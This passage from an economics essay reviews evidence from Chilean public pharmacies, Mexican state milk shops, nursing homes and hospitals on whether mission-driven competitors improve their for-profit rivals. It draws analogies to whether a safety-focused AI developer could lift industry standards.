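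Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people missed the example because they saw only the group's total. Low returns may matter just as much. Each unit given returned 0.375 units to every member, compared with 0.67 in the experiment with students. Weber and Murnighan also analysed older data from groups whose members could not see who had given what. People gave larger amounts in groups with a steady giver when each unit returned 0.75 to every member, but not when it returned 0.30. Those givers had emerged on their own, so the comparison can't establish cause, but it suggests that a good example works better when people get back more of what they give.

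Frontier AI companies can see much of what their few competitors do, which should help a good example spread. But they also compete for a prize, and a developer that slows down may lose its customers to the companies it hoped to influence. Giving games have no such prize, and a student who gives still receives a share of what everyone else gives.

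## What happened when public sellers entered private markets

Researchers in several countries have observed governments opening shops or schools near private ones. Unlike the laboratory games, these mixed oligopolies have real customers who can leave and private firms that can lose profits.

Price changes after a public seller enters a market are better evidence of its effect than a comparison of markets where the ownership mix settled long ago. In Chile, 146 of 344 counties opened a public pharmacy between 2015 and 2018. In 2014, before the first one opened, private pharmacies in those counties charged about 7% more than private pharmacies elsewhere. A comparison of the two groups in 2018 would therefore have mixed this earlier difference with the effect of the public pharmacies.

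When a public shop opens, researchers can compare prices at the same private shops before and after, then subtract the price change over the same months in places where no public shop opened. If private prices rise by 3% after an opening and by 2% where none has opened, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. This assumes that prices would otherwise have moved in parallel, which would be false if governments opened shops where prices were already rising faster than elsewhere. Researchers can check whether prices moved in parallel before the opening or, better, choose the locations by lottery.

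### Public pharmacies in Chile

Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, studied the opening of public pharmacies in Chile. Three chains held about 80% of the private market, and all three had taken part in a 2008 price-fixing scandal. A left-wing mayor opened the first public pharmacy in October 2015 and became very popular, and dozens of mayors from all parties soon opened their own.

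The public pharmacies sold the same drugs at 34% of the private price on average. They are nonprofits by law and charged little or no markup, and most bought through a state agency that also negotiates for public hospitals. Their service was worse. Each county had only one, so the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. They stocked an average of 2.2 products per drug, compared with 15.2 at private pharmacies. They also had shorter hours and longer waits.

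Larger counties and those with left-wing mayors tended to open public pharmacies earlier, but the order of opening had little to do with the local drug market. Some opened late because of health permit delays. Atal and colleagues followed monthly prices and sales in 66 local markets and found no unusual trend in the year before an opening. Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies were selling about 4% less and charging about 1% more, and both effects were still growing. Private pharmacies stocked the same number of products as before.

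By the end of 2018, the public pharmacies had only about 4% of the market, even though they charged a third of the usual price. Lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main reason. In October 2016, Atal and colleagues recruited 826 people who were leaving private pharmacies in Santiago and had not enrolled in a public one. They gave a randomly chosen group a flyer about the local public pharmacy, including its low prices and long waits. Two months later, they reached 514 participants. Among those who had received no flyer, 77% knew about the public pharmacy but only 2.8% had bought anything there. The flyer raised awareness by 7 percentage points and purchases by 2.3 points, though the estimate for purchases is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

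The small rise in private prices cancelled much of the benefit, because so many people paid it. If 3.9% of purchases move to a public pharmacy and everyone else pays 1% more, total spending becomes

0.961 × 1.01 + 0.039 × 0.34 × 1.01 ≈ 0.984

of what it was, a saving of 1.6%. If private prices had stayed the same, the saving would have been 2.6%. In money, the average person saved $3.40 a year out of $213. People who switched saved about $144, and people who stayed with private pharmacies paid about $2 more.

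Atal and colleagues estimate that a public pharmacy in every county would save consumers $61.5 million a year, 8.6% more than it would cost. The cost comparison is shaky because it relies on changes in total municipal spending and revenue that were too small to distinguish from zero. It also leaves out the value of convenience. The researchers found no effect on avoidable hospital stays but could not rule out a moderate one.

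### Why private prices rose

When a private pharmacy loses customers to a new competitor, it has a reason to cut its price. But if the customers who leave are the ones who cared most about price, those who remain will tolerate a higher one. In Chile, the second effect seems to have mattered more.

In an example with invented numbers, a private pharmacy buys a drug for 6 and has 100 possible customers. Sixty value convenience and would pay up to 20, while the other 40 would pay at most 15. At a price of 15, the pharmacy sells to everyone and makes a profit of 900. At 20, it sells to 60 people and makes 840, so it charges 15.

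Then a public pharmacy opens and charges 5. Of the 40 customers who would pay only 15, 20 live close to it and are just as happy to shop there. The private pharmacy can't win them back without selling below cost. The other 20 live too far from the public pharmacy to use it. If the private pharmacy still charges 15, it now sells to 80 people and earns 720. At 20 it still earns 840, so it raises its price.

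This holds only while the 60 convenience-minded customers have no interest in the public pharmacy. Suppose its service improves until buying the drug there is worth 12 to them. They would then gain 7 by going there, so to keep them, the private pharmacy has to offer a gain of at least 7 by charging no more than 13.

| Value of the public pharmacy's service to convenience-minded customers | Private pharmacy's best price |
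|---|---|
| No public pharmacy | 15 |
| 5 or less | 20 |
| 6 | 19 |
| 8 | 15 |
| 12 | 13 |
| 14 | 11 |

The public pharmacy pushes the price below its original level once people who value the private pharmacy's service at 20 value the public one's at more than 10. The public pharmacy can therefore be worse than its rival, but it must be good enough to tempt the customers its rival most wants to keep.

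Atal and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they simulated a market in which customers' tastes vary continuously. They varied how much the average customer valued the existing firm relative to the entrant, from equally to ten times as much. When the entrant's quality was low relative to the existing firm's, it won few customers and the existing firm was more likely to raise its price. A price cut became more likely as the entrant's relative quality rose. Price rises were also more likely when customers who valued one firm highly tended to value the other little, and when tastes varied widely. The simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not give a quality threshold for Chile.

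The Chilean data give mixed support to the reversal. Prices rose by 0.7% in markets where private pharmacies tended to be near a public one and by 1.3% where they were further away, which fits the idea that a closer substitute restrains prices more. The comparison by product range is harder to use because the paper's text and table disagree. Atal and colleagues write that prices rose more where the public pharmacy offered relatively little variety, but their table shows a rise of 1.3% where it offered more and 0.7% where it offered less. If the table is right, a slightly better public entrant may at first lead to larger private price rises, because it attracts more of the price-sensitive customers before it appeals to anyone else.

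A safety-focused AI developer with a much weaker model could divide its market in the same way, leaving its rivals with the customers who care least about safety. To avoid this, the developer needs a model that customers who care mainly about capability would seriously consider. This is a good argument for staying close to the frontier, but not for leading it.

### State milk shops in Mexico

A cheap, inferior public product does not always push private prices up. Mexico's government sells milk through its own shops at about a third of the average private price. A blind tasting in *Should the Government Sell You Goods?* (Jiménez-Hernández and Seira, 2022) confirmed that people consider this milk worse than private brands. Customers also need a ration card and have to queue at set times, sometimes at 6:30 a.m.

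In 2013 and 2014, a national campaign against hunger opened hundreds of new shops. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira divided the country into hexagons and used a panel of several thousand households to track purchases in 230 hexagons where a shop opened. A year after an opening, households were 10 percentage points more likely to buy state milk and 3 points less likely to buy private milk. After two years, the average price people paid for private milk had fallen by 2.3%. Prices of soft drinks, yogurt and cereal did not change, so a general fall in local demand probably doesn't explain the drop.

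Some of the fall may come from people buying different kinds of milk. In a separate comparison, households living 5.8 kilometres closer to a state shop paid about 3% less for private milk. That gap shrank by three quarters when the researchers compared milk of the same type. Private firms may therefore have cut the price of a given carton by less than 2.3%.

Two other findings suggest that the state milk restrained private prices. Private milk that closely resembled it was 5% cheaper for households 5.8 kilometres closer to a shop, while other private milk was 1% cheaper, which was not statistically significant. In August 2013 the government raised its price by 33 centavos after inflation, and private prices rose by 34 centavos within about a week. The government had begun paying farmers more two months earlier, which could also have pushed up private prices, but the largest private firms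 produce their own milk and they raised prices too. Still, this was a single nationwide change, so there was no unaffected region for comparison.

The difference from Chile probably comes from who was willing to buy the public product. State milk made up about a quarter of the milk that surveyed households bought, while public pharmacies had 4% of the drug market. In an average month, 20% of households with low socioeconomic status and 12% of those with high status bought state milk, so a private dairy that raised its price could not count on keeping its better-off customers. Jiménez-Hernández and Seira did not test this explanation against others, such as differences in how private firms compete in the two countries.

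The Mexican case suggests that an AI developer can discipline its rivals with a product that most people consider worse, as long as many of the rivals' customers would use it. However, the government paid 40% to 50% of the cost of producing and distributing state milk, and private investors would be unlikely to cover that share of a developer's costs indefinitely.

### Entrants that were close substitutes

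An experiment in the Dominican Republic gives cleaner evidence about entry, although the new sellers had no public mission. Poor families received a government payment that they could spend only at approved grocery shops. Because the number of approved shops was limited, each had some power over prices. Busso and Galiani (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Competition on Prices and Quality*, randomly assigned between zero and three additional shops to each of 72 districts. Sixty-one shops joined, but many districts did not get the number assigned to them, mostly because some applicants failed inspections.

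Six months later, existing shops in the targeted neighbourhoods charged about 2% less in districts assigned at least one new shop. After correcting for districts that did not follow their assignment, Busso and Galiani estimated that actual entry cut prices by 5% to 6%. Shoppers also rated the service better, and existing shops did not switch to cheaper brands to make up for the lower prices.

The new shops were ordinary private businesses that sold similar brands to the existing shops at similar prices. Their effect was at least as large as that of Mexico's state shops. An improvement in rivals after a mission-driven firm enters may therefore come simply from having another good competitor. None of these studies compares a mission-driven firm with a profit-seeking entrant of similar quality, which would be necessary to show that the mission matters.

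Dinerstein, Otero and Neilson (2020) found in *The Equilibrium Effects of Public Provision in Education Markets* that when a new public school opened, many private schools closed, and those that survived cut their fees and improved their quality. In an AI race, fewer competitors could mean less pressure to hurry, but a safety-focused developer would have to take a great deal of business from its rivals to drive any of them out.

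An experiment in rural Pakistan bears more directly on whether a mission-driven firm should move up to the frontier, because it improved public schools that already existed. Andrabi, Bau and colleagues (2024), in *Crowding in Private Quality*, studied a programme that gave grants to public schools in randomly chosen villages. Four years after the programme began, test scores in those villages' public schools were 0.2 standard deviations higher than in villages without the grants. Scores in private schools, which received no grants, were also 0.2 standard deviations higher. Private schools improved more if they were close to a public school or in a village with better public schools.

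This is strong evidence that a better public competitor can raise its rivals' quality, and that the effect depends on whether it is a real alternative. But the private schools improved at teaching, which parents were paying for and the public schools had already become better at. The closest equivalent in AI is capability, so the result supports the racing objection more directly than it supports the race to the top.

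## Nursing homes: do nonprofit competitors raise for-profit quality?

American nursing homes are the most direct test of Hirth's prediction that trusted nonprofits improve their for-profit rivals. Cho and Zhu (2025), in *Limiting For-Profit Provision in Nursing Home Markets*, count 10,437 for-profit homes in 2018 and 4,463 run by charities, religious organisations or governments. About 60% of residents rely on Medicaid, a government programme for people who have used up their savings. Medicaid sets its own rates, as does Medicare, which pays for short stays after hospital treatment. Homes therefore compete largely on quality.

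The prediction requires nonprofit homes to provide better care in the first place, and their presence must then cause for-profit homes to improve.

### How much better nonprofit care is

Nonprofit homes seem to be slightly better on average. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) summarises a review of 82 studies. The review's pooled estimates give nonprofit homes about 11% more or better-qualified staff and 9% fewer pressure sores. Nonprofits also broke fewer regulations and restrained fewer residents, but those differences could be due to chance. All the statistically significant results favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profits in three.

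These averages may be misleading because patients are not assigned to homes at random. If sicker patients choose nonprofits, for example, nonprofit care will look worse than it is. Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) addressed this with an *instrumental variable*, a factor that changes which home a patient enters but does not otherwise affect the patient's recovery. Their instrument was how much closer a patient lived to the nearest nonprofit home than to the nearest for-profit one. Someone who lives 2 km from a nonprofit and 6 km from a for-profit is more likely to enter the nonprofit than someone with the distances reversed. If people in these two situations are otherwise alike, any difference in how well they recover must come from the homes.

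Among patients admitted nationwide in 2004 and early 2005 for care after a hospital stay, those in nonprofit homes returned to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and ability to look after themselves. Healthcare Economist's *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013) reports that the simpler comparison, without the correction, had shown no consistent advantage for either type of home. The correction made nonprofits look better, as one would expect if they had been taking the harder cases.

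Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues (2014) applied the same method to long-stay residents and again found fewer hospital admissions from nonprofit homes. The estimated effect was at least as large as in the uncorrected comparison. They also found signs that nonprofits are slower to send an ill resident to hospital. Ronald and colleagues suggest that for-profits transfer residents partly to avoid the cost of nursing them through an acute illness. A transfer shifts that cost to someone else and exposes the resident to infections, falls and delirium.

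The distance method has a weakness. Cho and Zhu found that nonprofits are relatively more common in richer neighbourhoods, so people who live near one may recover better because they have more money. Even so, the results agree with most of the earlier research, and it is reasonable to accept that nonprofit homes provide somewhat better care.

Nonprofit nursing homes do better than for-profits mainly in things that families cannot see. In *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, Avner Ben-Ner and two colleagues compared homes within the same Minnesota counties. State law requires homes to charge the same price for residents with the same medical condition, so a for-profit cannot offer worse care at a discount. For-profits and nonprofits did not differ significantly in falls, infections or violations that a visitor might notice. But nonprofits had about 14% fewer of the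 less visible violations, such as failing to test an emergency generator. Their residents were 1.4% more satisfied and rated their relationships with staff and other residents 2% higher.

Nonprofits ran 60% of the Minnesota homes, so a spillover should have been fairly strong there. The pattern fits Hirth's theory, because a for-profit has a reason to match its rivals only on qualities that at least some families can judge. However, competition among good homes, whether nonprofit or for-profit, could also even out visible quality. If the theory is right, a trusted AI developer would not improve its rivals' precautions where no customer can check them.

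Evidence from abroad is more mixed. Nonprofits historically dominated the German market, as Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck note in *Entry Decisions and Asymmetric Competition Between Non-Profit and For-Profit Homes*. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* found that for-profits had lower ratings than nonprofits in 23 of 30 comparisons at similar prices, but that ownership and price together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality. Hirth's theory predicts a small gap where nonprofits are common, but German homes generally had very good ratings, which left little room for a large gap. In Australia, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* linked both for-profit and nonprofit homes to more hospital admissions than government homes, though nonprofits had lower mortality than the other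 two types in some regions.

### Grabowski and Hirth's test of the spillover

Grabowski and Hirth tested whether the nonprofit advantage spreads to competitors. They treated each county as a market and asked whether for-profit homes were better where nonprofits had a larger share.

A simple comparison of counties would have selection bias, because nonprofit homes are more common in richer areas. Cho and Zhu found that both nonprofit and for-profit homes in those areas serve more residents who pay privately, and that these residents care more about staffing than Medicaid residents do.

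To separate cause from selection, Grabowski and Hirth used two instruments for the nonprofit share of nursing homes. The first was growth in demand for nursing-home care. For-profits can raise money from investors, so they can probably expand faster when demand rises, which lowers the nonprofit share. The second was the nonprofit share of local hospitals, since a place that supports charitable hospitals probably supports charitable nursing homes too. With these instruments, they found that a larger nonprofit share raises quality at for-profit homes and in the market as a whole.

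If nonprofits gained market share, average quality would rise even without a spillover, because more residents would live in the better type of home. Suppose nonprofits have 11% more staff than for-profits and their share grows from 30% to 40%. Average staffing then rises by about 1.1% of the for-profit level even if no home changes. For a spillover to add as much again, the remaining for-profits, with 60% of the market, would have to increase their staffing by about 1.8%. The improvement at for-profit homes is therefore the important result for the race to the top.

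That result is only as good as the instruments. Suppose counties with many nonprofit hospitals have a nonprofit share of nursing homes that is 10 percentage points higher, and their for-profit homes have 2% more staff. The method attributes the whole 2% to the 10 points, which gives an effect of 0.2% per point. But if nonprofit hospitals directly cause nearby nursing homes to hire 1% more staff, the true effect is only 0.1% per point. In general,

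estimated effect = true effect + (instrument's direct effect on quality)/(instrument's effect on nonprofit share).

If an instrument shifts the nonprofit share only slightly, even a small direct effect on quality causes a large error.

Both instruments could plausibly affect quality directly. Grabowski and Hirth acknowledged that hospitals compete with nursing homes for some patients, so the type of hospital nearby could change how a nursing home behaves. Ben-Ner and colleagues also thought demand was likely to be correlated with quality. In a fast-growing county, for example, beds may fill whether or not the care is good. Growth would then be associated with fewer nonprofits and worse care even if nonprofits had no effect on their rivals, and the estimated spillover would be too large. If growth brought in newer and better homes, the estimate would be too small. Ben-Ner and colleagues concluded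 that a good instrument for ownership is very hard to find.

Counties are also a rough measure of which homes compete with each other. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, a study of nursing-home takeovers, cites evidence that half of residents choose a home within seven kilometres of where they lived before. A for-profit home may have no nonprofit nearby even if nonprofits serve half the county.

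Other research supports Grabowski and Hirth's finding. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Grabowski and Castle that linked a higher nonprofit share to higher quality at both for-profit and nonprofit homes. Ronald and colleagues write that for-profit care is generally better in regions where nonprofit or public homes dominate, and suggest that the public sector may raise the standard for everybody. These are correlations, and richer or more demanding residents could also explain them.

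A more convincing test would follow for-profit homes before and after a nonprofit neighbour changed its type, as researchers did when public pharmacies opened in Chile. Cho and Zhu's figures imply about 270 conversions between the two types in an average year, but homes do not convert at random. Ronald and colleagues note that for-profits that become nonprofits tend to improve both before and after converting, so the new status cannot explain all the improvement. Cho and Zhu know of no policy change that shifted the mix of owners for reasons unrelated to quality.

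Grabowski and Hirth's result is therefore moderate evidence that mission-driven competitors can improve profit-seeking ones. But it concerns nonprofits' market share, not whether they run the best homes. The equivalent for an AI developer is having a large share of customers rather than the best model.

### Billing where for-profits dominate

Competitors can also influence conduct that residents never notice. Medicare pays nursing homes more for patients in some categories than in others, and a home has some control over which category it reports. According to *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2016), nonprofits were less likely than for-profits to put patients in the highest-paying categories, but both types of home put more of their patients there as for-profits came to dominate a market.

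This suggests that profit-seeking firms can change mission-driven ones. Ronald and colleagues describe the same tendency more broadly, saying that where most homes are for-profit, some nonprofits focus on revenue in ways that lower quality. Newhouse's theory of nonprofits predicts this kind of drift.

The billing result also supports the race to the top, because for-profits claimed the highest payments less often where nonprofits had more of the market. Aggressive billing is an externality because taxpayers bear the cost, and families have little reason to leave a home over it. If the relationship is causal, nonprofits can restrain their rivals even when customers do not care. This could happen because managers copy what they think is normal locally, or because a home fears an audit if it bills far more than its neighbours. But markets dominated by for-profits might have more patients who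 need expensive care, in which case the higher payments would be justified.

Nobody knows whether nonprofit homes influenced for-profit homes more than the reverse. The majority's conventions probably matter more than one firm's example, which should worry a mission-driven AI developer. A developer with several profit-driven rivals is in much the same position as a nonprofit home in a market dominated by for-profits, where the nonprofit is more likely to change than its competitors.

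### A market in which the mission lowers rivals' quality

Cho and Zhu tried to find out what would happen if nonprofit homes lost their mission. They built a model of how residents choose homes and how homes choose prices and staffing, and estimated it with California data from 2000 to 2010. In their model, nonprofits act as if each extra day of care were worth $33 to them beyond what they earn from it, or 18% of their average private price. The for-profit figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

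The estimates also support the idea that residents trust nonprofits. They imply that a typical private-pay resident would pay about $32 more a day for a nonprofit with the same number of nursing hours. Some of that may be for better food or rooms, which the data do not cover.

Cho and Zhu then changed one assumption at a time for the 2005 Santa Barbara market, a small one with three nonprofits and four for-profits. They measured quality by the hours that registered and licensed practical nurses worked per resident per day.

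| Version of the market | For-profit price per day | For-profit nursing hours | Nonprofit price per day | Nonprofit nursing hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | $191 | 0.88 | $209 | 1.19 |
| Nonprofits have no mission | $195 | 0.96 | $248 | 2.83 |
| For-profits lose their cost advantage with Medicaid residents | $194 | 0.73 | $210 | 0.86 |

In the model, nonprofits' mission to care for more people makes for-profit prices about 2% lower and for-profit quality about 8% lower than they would be without it. Residents respond more to price than to staffing, so the best way for nonprofits to attract them is to cut both, and the for-profits then do the same. In Brhlíková's theoretical model, a nonprofit that wanted many customers had a similar effect on its rival.

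The table also includes a different explanation for nonprofit homes' high quality. For-profits can look after Medicaid residents more cheaply, so nonprofits avoid competing with them directly and provide better care to people who will pay for it. When for-profits lose their cost advantage, nonprofits compete for Medicaid residents too and cut their own nursing hours by more than a quarter. In this account, the two types of home divide the market, and the nonprofits' example does little to improve the for-profits.

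This is an important challenge to Grabowski and Hirth, but it does not refute them. Cho and Zhu could not separate a desire for quality from the other motives, so they assumed that a nonprofit's mission was only to care for more people. A nonprofit that valued quality for its own sake might push its rivals in the other direction. The calculation also covers only one small market. Its figure of 2.83 hours for nonprofits without a mission is about twice the national average for all homes, which makes the size of the change hard to believe.

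Cho and Zhu also simulated a ban on some for-profit homes in small markets. When nonprofits took over the banned homes, residents lost $2.7 million a year in the median case, mainly because prices rose to cover the nonprofits' higher costs. When the homes simply closed, the median was a gain of $1.3 million, but residents were worse off in about 45% of cases and many on Medicaid no longer had a place. An imaginary planner set prices and staffing after the ban, so the simulations do not predict how the remaining homes would respond. They show that more mission-driven providers can be bad for people who want something cheaper.

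### Payment rates, star ratings and private equity

Paying nursing homes more may improve care much more reliably than giving them better competitors. In *Incentivizing Better Quality of Care*, Hackmann (2017) modeled nursing homes in Pennsylvania and estimated that a 10% increase in Medicaid rates would raise the number of skilled nurses per resident by 8.8%. Policies that increased competition raised staffing only a little. If Hackmann's measure is comparable to the one behind nonprofits' 11% staffing advantage, raising Medicaid rates by about 12.5% would raise staffing at the average home as much as converting it from for-profit to nonprofit. Hackmann did not study competition from nonprofits separately, so a trusted competitor might have a larger effect than an ordinary one.

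Some owners respond to competition much more than others. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* follows 1,001 for-profit homes that private-equity firms bought and 4,461 similar for-profit homes that they didn't buy. Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, to increase their profits. In highly competitive markets, the new owners raised spending on nursing staff by $2.08 per resident per day, or about 3%. In less competitive markets, they hired more registered nurses but paid for them entirely by cutting other nursing staff.

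This helps explain why studies of private equity disagree. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) found that residents of homes bought by private-equity firms had more emergency visits and avoidable hospital admissions than residents of other for-profit homes. This result is an average, so quality could still have improved where owners had to compete.

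Private-equity owners also responded strongly when quality became easier to see. In December 2008, the federal government began rating every home from one to five stars. One-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share, and five-star homes gained more than 6%. Private-equity homes then raised registered nurses' share of nursing hours, which had averaged about 11%, by 1.8 percentage points more than comparable homes did. They also improved more on health inspections and other rated measures.

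*Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* compares only for-profit homes, so it cannot show how they respond to a nonprofit. But it shows that very profit-driven firms can improve quickly without a mission-driven rival if customers can compare quality and switch. Public safety ratings might have the same effect on AI companies, at least for failures that harm their own customers. Hackmann's result is a better guide for risks to other people, because payments and fines work even when customers are indifferent.

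## Hospitals: services, costs and prices in mixed markets

Among American hospitals, for-profits seem to change nonprofits at least as much as nonprofits change them. This is close to the reverse of what Grabowski and Hirth found in nursing homes. Nonprofits' weak influence is surprising because they hold a large majority of the market, which a mission-driven AI developer does not. From 1988 to 2005, nonprofits ran about 65% of urban hospitals and admitted 74% of urban patients, while for-profits ran 18% and admitted 11%. Governments ran the rest.

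### Which services hospitals offer

A hospital manager can't easily turn away an unprofitable patient, and the law sometimes forbids it, but the manager can decide whether to offer a psychiatric emergency service at all. *Hospital ownership and medical services* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2009) therefore examines which of 45 services hospitals offered, using yearly surveys of American urban hospitals from 1988 to 2005.

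They sorted the services by profitability, using earlier research, payment reports and interviews with doctors and administrators. Open-heart surgery made money because most of its patients had good insurance. Psychiatric emergency care lost money because many of its patients were poor and had little or no insurance.

For each hospital, Horwitz and Nichols calculated the *for-profit share* of its market, the part that profit-seeking providers serve. They gave nearby hospitals more weight than distant ones and left out the hospital itself. They compared hospitals in markets where this share was above 15% with those in markets where it was below 10%, after adjusting for size, teaching status, local competition and detailed census data. The table shows the difference in percentage points. A positive number means hospitals in markets with more for-profits were more likely to offer the service.

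| Service | Nonprofits | Government hospitals | For-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable) | +4.8 | +4.9 | −1.7 |
| MRI scans (profitable) | +5.8 | +7.1 | +1.1 |
| Neonatal intensive care (profitable) | +6.6 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| HIV/AIDS treatment (unprofitable) | −5.9 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable) | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.7 |
| Outpatient drug and alcohol treatment (unprofitable) | −9.1 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
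| Trauma centre (unprofitable) | −2.3 | +4.7 | −8.2 |

Nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours were less likely to offer 17 of the 18 unprofitable services, and 14 of those differences were statistically significant. The gaps are large enough to matter to patients. Only about 45% of all the hospitals had psychiatric emergency care, so a six-point difference is roughly an eighth of that share. The results for profitable services were less consistent. These nonprofits were clearly more likely to offer five of the 19, but eight points less likely to offer sports medicine.

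Two services whose profitability changed provide better evidence. From 1993 to 1997, Medicare's rules made home health care and skilled nursing very profitable for hospitals. During those years, nonprofits in for-profit markets were 5.6 percentage points more likely than other nonprofits to offer home health care and 8.7 points more likely to offer skilled nursing. After Congress cut the payments in 1997, nonprofits in for-profit markets also dropped these services faster than other nonprofits in some versions of the analysis. A permanent difference between towns wouldn't easily explain a gap that widens and narrows with a service's profitability.

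These results led Horwitz and Nichols to favour Newhouse's theory of nonprofits over Weisbrod's, but the for-profits' behaviour matters more for the race to the top. If nonprofits raised the standard for everyone, for-profits surrounded by nonprofits should offer more of the unprofitable services. Horwitz and Nichols found no systematic pattern of this kind, although a few services, such as trauma centres, did differ significantly.

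Their analysis of all the services together is less clear-cut than this conclusion. The next table uses coefficients from that analysis to compare the odds that a hospital offers a service in markets with many for-profits and in other markets.

| Hospital type | Odds of offering an unprofitable service | Odds of offering a profitable service |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 26% lower | 14% higher |
| Government | 19% lower | 12% higher |
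| For-profit | 12% lower | 3% lower |

The 12% figure for for-profits is statistically significant and in the direction that the race to the top predicts. But all three types of hospital offered fewer unprofitable services in these markets, which suggests that something about the places themselves discouraged them. If the for-profits' figures measure only that local factor, then after subtracting them, nonprofits' odds of offering an unprofitable service are about 15% lower where for-profits are common, and their odds of offering a profitable one are about 18% higher. This adjustment reduces the for-profits' apparent influence on nonprofits by almost half for unprofitable services.

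### How much of the pattern is selection

The main reason for doubt comes from Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger (1994), who found that for-profit hospitals tend to choose places where fewer people need free care. After accounting for location, they found that nonprofits and for-profits treated similar numbers of uninsured patients. The gaps in services could likewise reflect who lives nearby.

Horwitz and Nichols answered that their census data covered income, age, education, employment and travel times, which should capture much of the local demand. They got similar results when they classified each market by its for-profit share in the first year they observed the hospital, so later moves by for-profits into attractive markets can't explain the pattern. They also pointed out that for-profits do not choose their locations freely, since most bought nonprofits that were willing to sell or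 built in areas with growing populations.

A stricter test uses *fixed effects*, which compare each urban area only with itself in other years, removing the influence of anything about it that stays the same. In this test, nonprofits still tended to add some heart services and MRI scanners as the for-profit share rose, and to drop trauma and psychiatric emergency care, but almost none of these results were statistically significant. This is weak confirmation at best, though even a real effect would have been hard to detect because for-profit shares barely changed within most urban areas.

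The rural evidence allows a clearer comparison. In *Rural Hospital Ownership*, Horwitz and Nichols (2011) examined 37 services at hospitals outside urban areas over the same years. Because for-profits were scarcer there, the researchers counted a market as for-profit if for-profits had at least 5% of nearby admissions. In such markets, 15.5% of nonprofits would be expected to offer psychiatric emergency care, compared with 23.3% in other rural markets. The table gives the average differences across all services, in percentage points, before and after adding fixed effects for each service at each hospital.

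| Hospitals in for-profit markets compared with others | Without fixed effects | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, unprofitable services | −5.6 | −1.0 |
| Nonprofits, profitable services | −2.6 | +1.5 |
| For-profits, unprofitable services | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| For-profits, profitable services | −3.1 | −0.3 |

Adding fixed effects removes more than four fifths of the difference in unprofitable services at nonprofits and reverses the difference in profitable ones. The remaining difference in unprofitable services is statistically significant and in the expected direction, but small. Fixed effects rely on markets where ownership was changing, and those markets may be unusual. Still, the rural results suggest that selection accounts for a good part of the large gaps between markets.

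Horwitz and Nichols ended by suggesting that a nonprofit's biggest contribution may be its influence on for-profit competitors. Their rural figures give little support to this, because for-profits' provision of unprofitable services hardly differed between the two kinds of market, with or without fixed effects.

Ownership itself made a much clearer difference. When home health care was profitable, the share of rural for-profit hospitals offering it rose from under 20% to 66%, then fell to 33% when profits declined. At nonprofits the share rose from 35% to 65% and fell only to 58%. A mission can therefore make a firm more likely to keep offering a service after its profits decline, without making its rivals more likely to do so.

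### For-profits and the cost of treating heart attacks

For-profit influence need not be harmful. Kessler and McClellan (2001), in *The Effects of Hospital Ownership on Medical Productivity*, studied about 1.66 million elderly Medicare patients who had a new heart attack between 1985 and 1996. They measured hospital spending on each patient over the next year and recorded whether the patient died or returned to hospital with heart trouble.

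A direct comparison made for-profits look worse than nonprofits. Their patients cost 2.2% more and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to die within a year. To correct for selection, Kessler and McClellan worked in three stages:

1. They predicted each patient's choice of hospital from the distances to nearby hospitals, the hospitals' characteristics, and the patient's age, sex and race.
2. They added up these predictions to estimate how many patients from each zip code would go to for-profits, whichever hospitals they actually chose.
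3. They tested how spending and health changed within a zip code as this predicted for-profit presence changed.

Spending was 2.4% lower, or about $415 less per patient in 1994 dollars, in areas where the predicted for-profit presence was above the median. The share of patients who died within a year differed by only 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. At the central estimate, the other areas spent more than $1 million extra for each additional survivor. At the end of the margin of error least favourable to for-profits, the figure was about $120,000, which many people would think worth paying.

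Kessler and McClellan inferred that most of the saving came from changes at the other hospitals. Their method can't separate the for-profits' own costs from their influence on neighbouring hospitals, but the size of the saving supports their inference. If for-profits treated 10% of an area's patients and no other hospital changed, they would have to spend 24% less per patient than the others to lower average spending by 2.4%. In direct comparisons, spending at the two types of hospital differs by only a few per cent.

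The saving also appeared where for-profits treated a very small share of patients. In the median area, nonprofits could expect 77 patients for every one who went to a for-profit. Areas between the median and the top quarter spent 2.1% less than areas below the median, and areas in the top quarter spent only a further 1.1% less, despite having many more for-profit patients. If the saving came only from the for-profits' own patients, it should have grown roughly in proportion to their number.

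The timing also supports a causal effect. Spending did not fall significantly in the two periods before an area's for-profit presence rose above the median. It was 1.2% lower when the rise happened, and an estimated 1.2% and 1.8% lower in the next two periods. So for-profits had probably not just moved to places where costs were already falling. The results also held when Kessler and McClellan accounted for local income, education and hospitals' financial difficulties.

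However, the same test casts some doubt on the claim that health outcomes were virtually the same. One period after the rise in for-profit presence, deaths within a year were 0.9 points higher, a statistically significant increase. The estimates for the periods just before and after that one were −0.6 and +0.4 points, neither of them significant, so the increase could be noise. It is still a reason not to assume that the saving came without harm to patients.

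About half of the saving came from a lower Medicare index of local hospital labour costs. If for-profits simply push down pay, Medicare gains what hospital staff lose, and care has not become more efficient. Some of the other savings look more like real gains in efficiency. In a summary for the Hoover Institution, Kessler wrote that when an area's elderly population shrinks, for-profits close unneeded beds quickly, while nonprofits take much longer.

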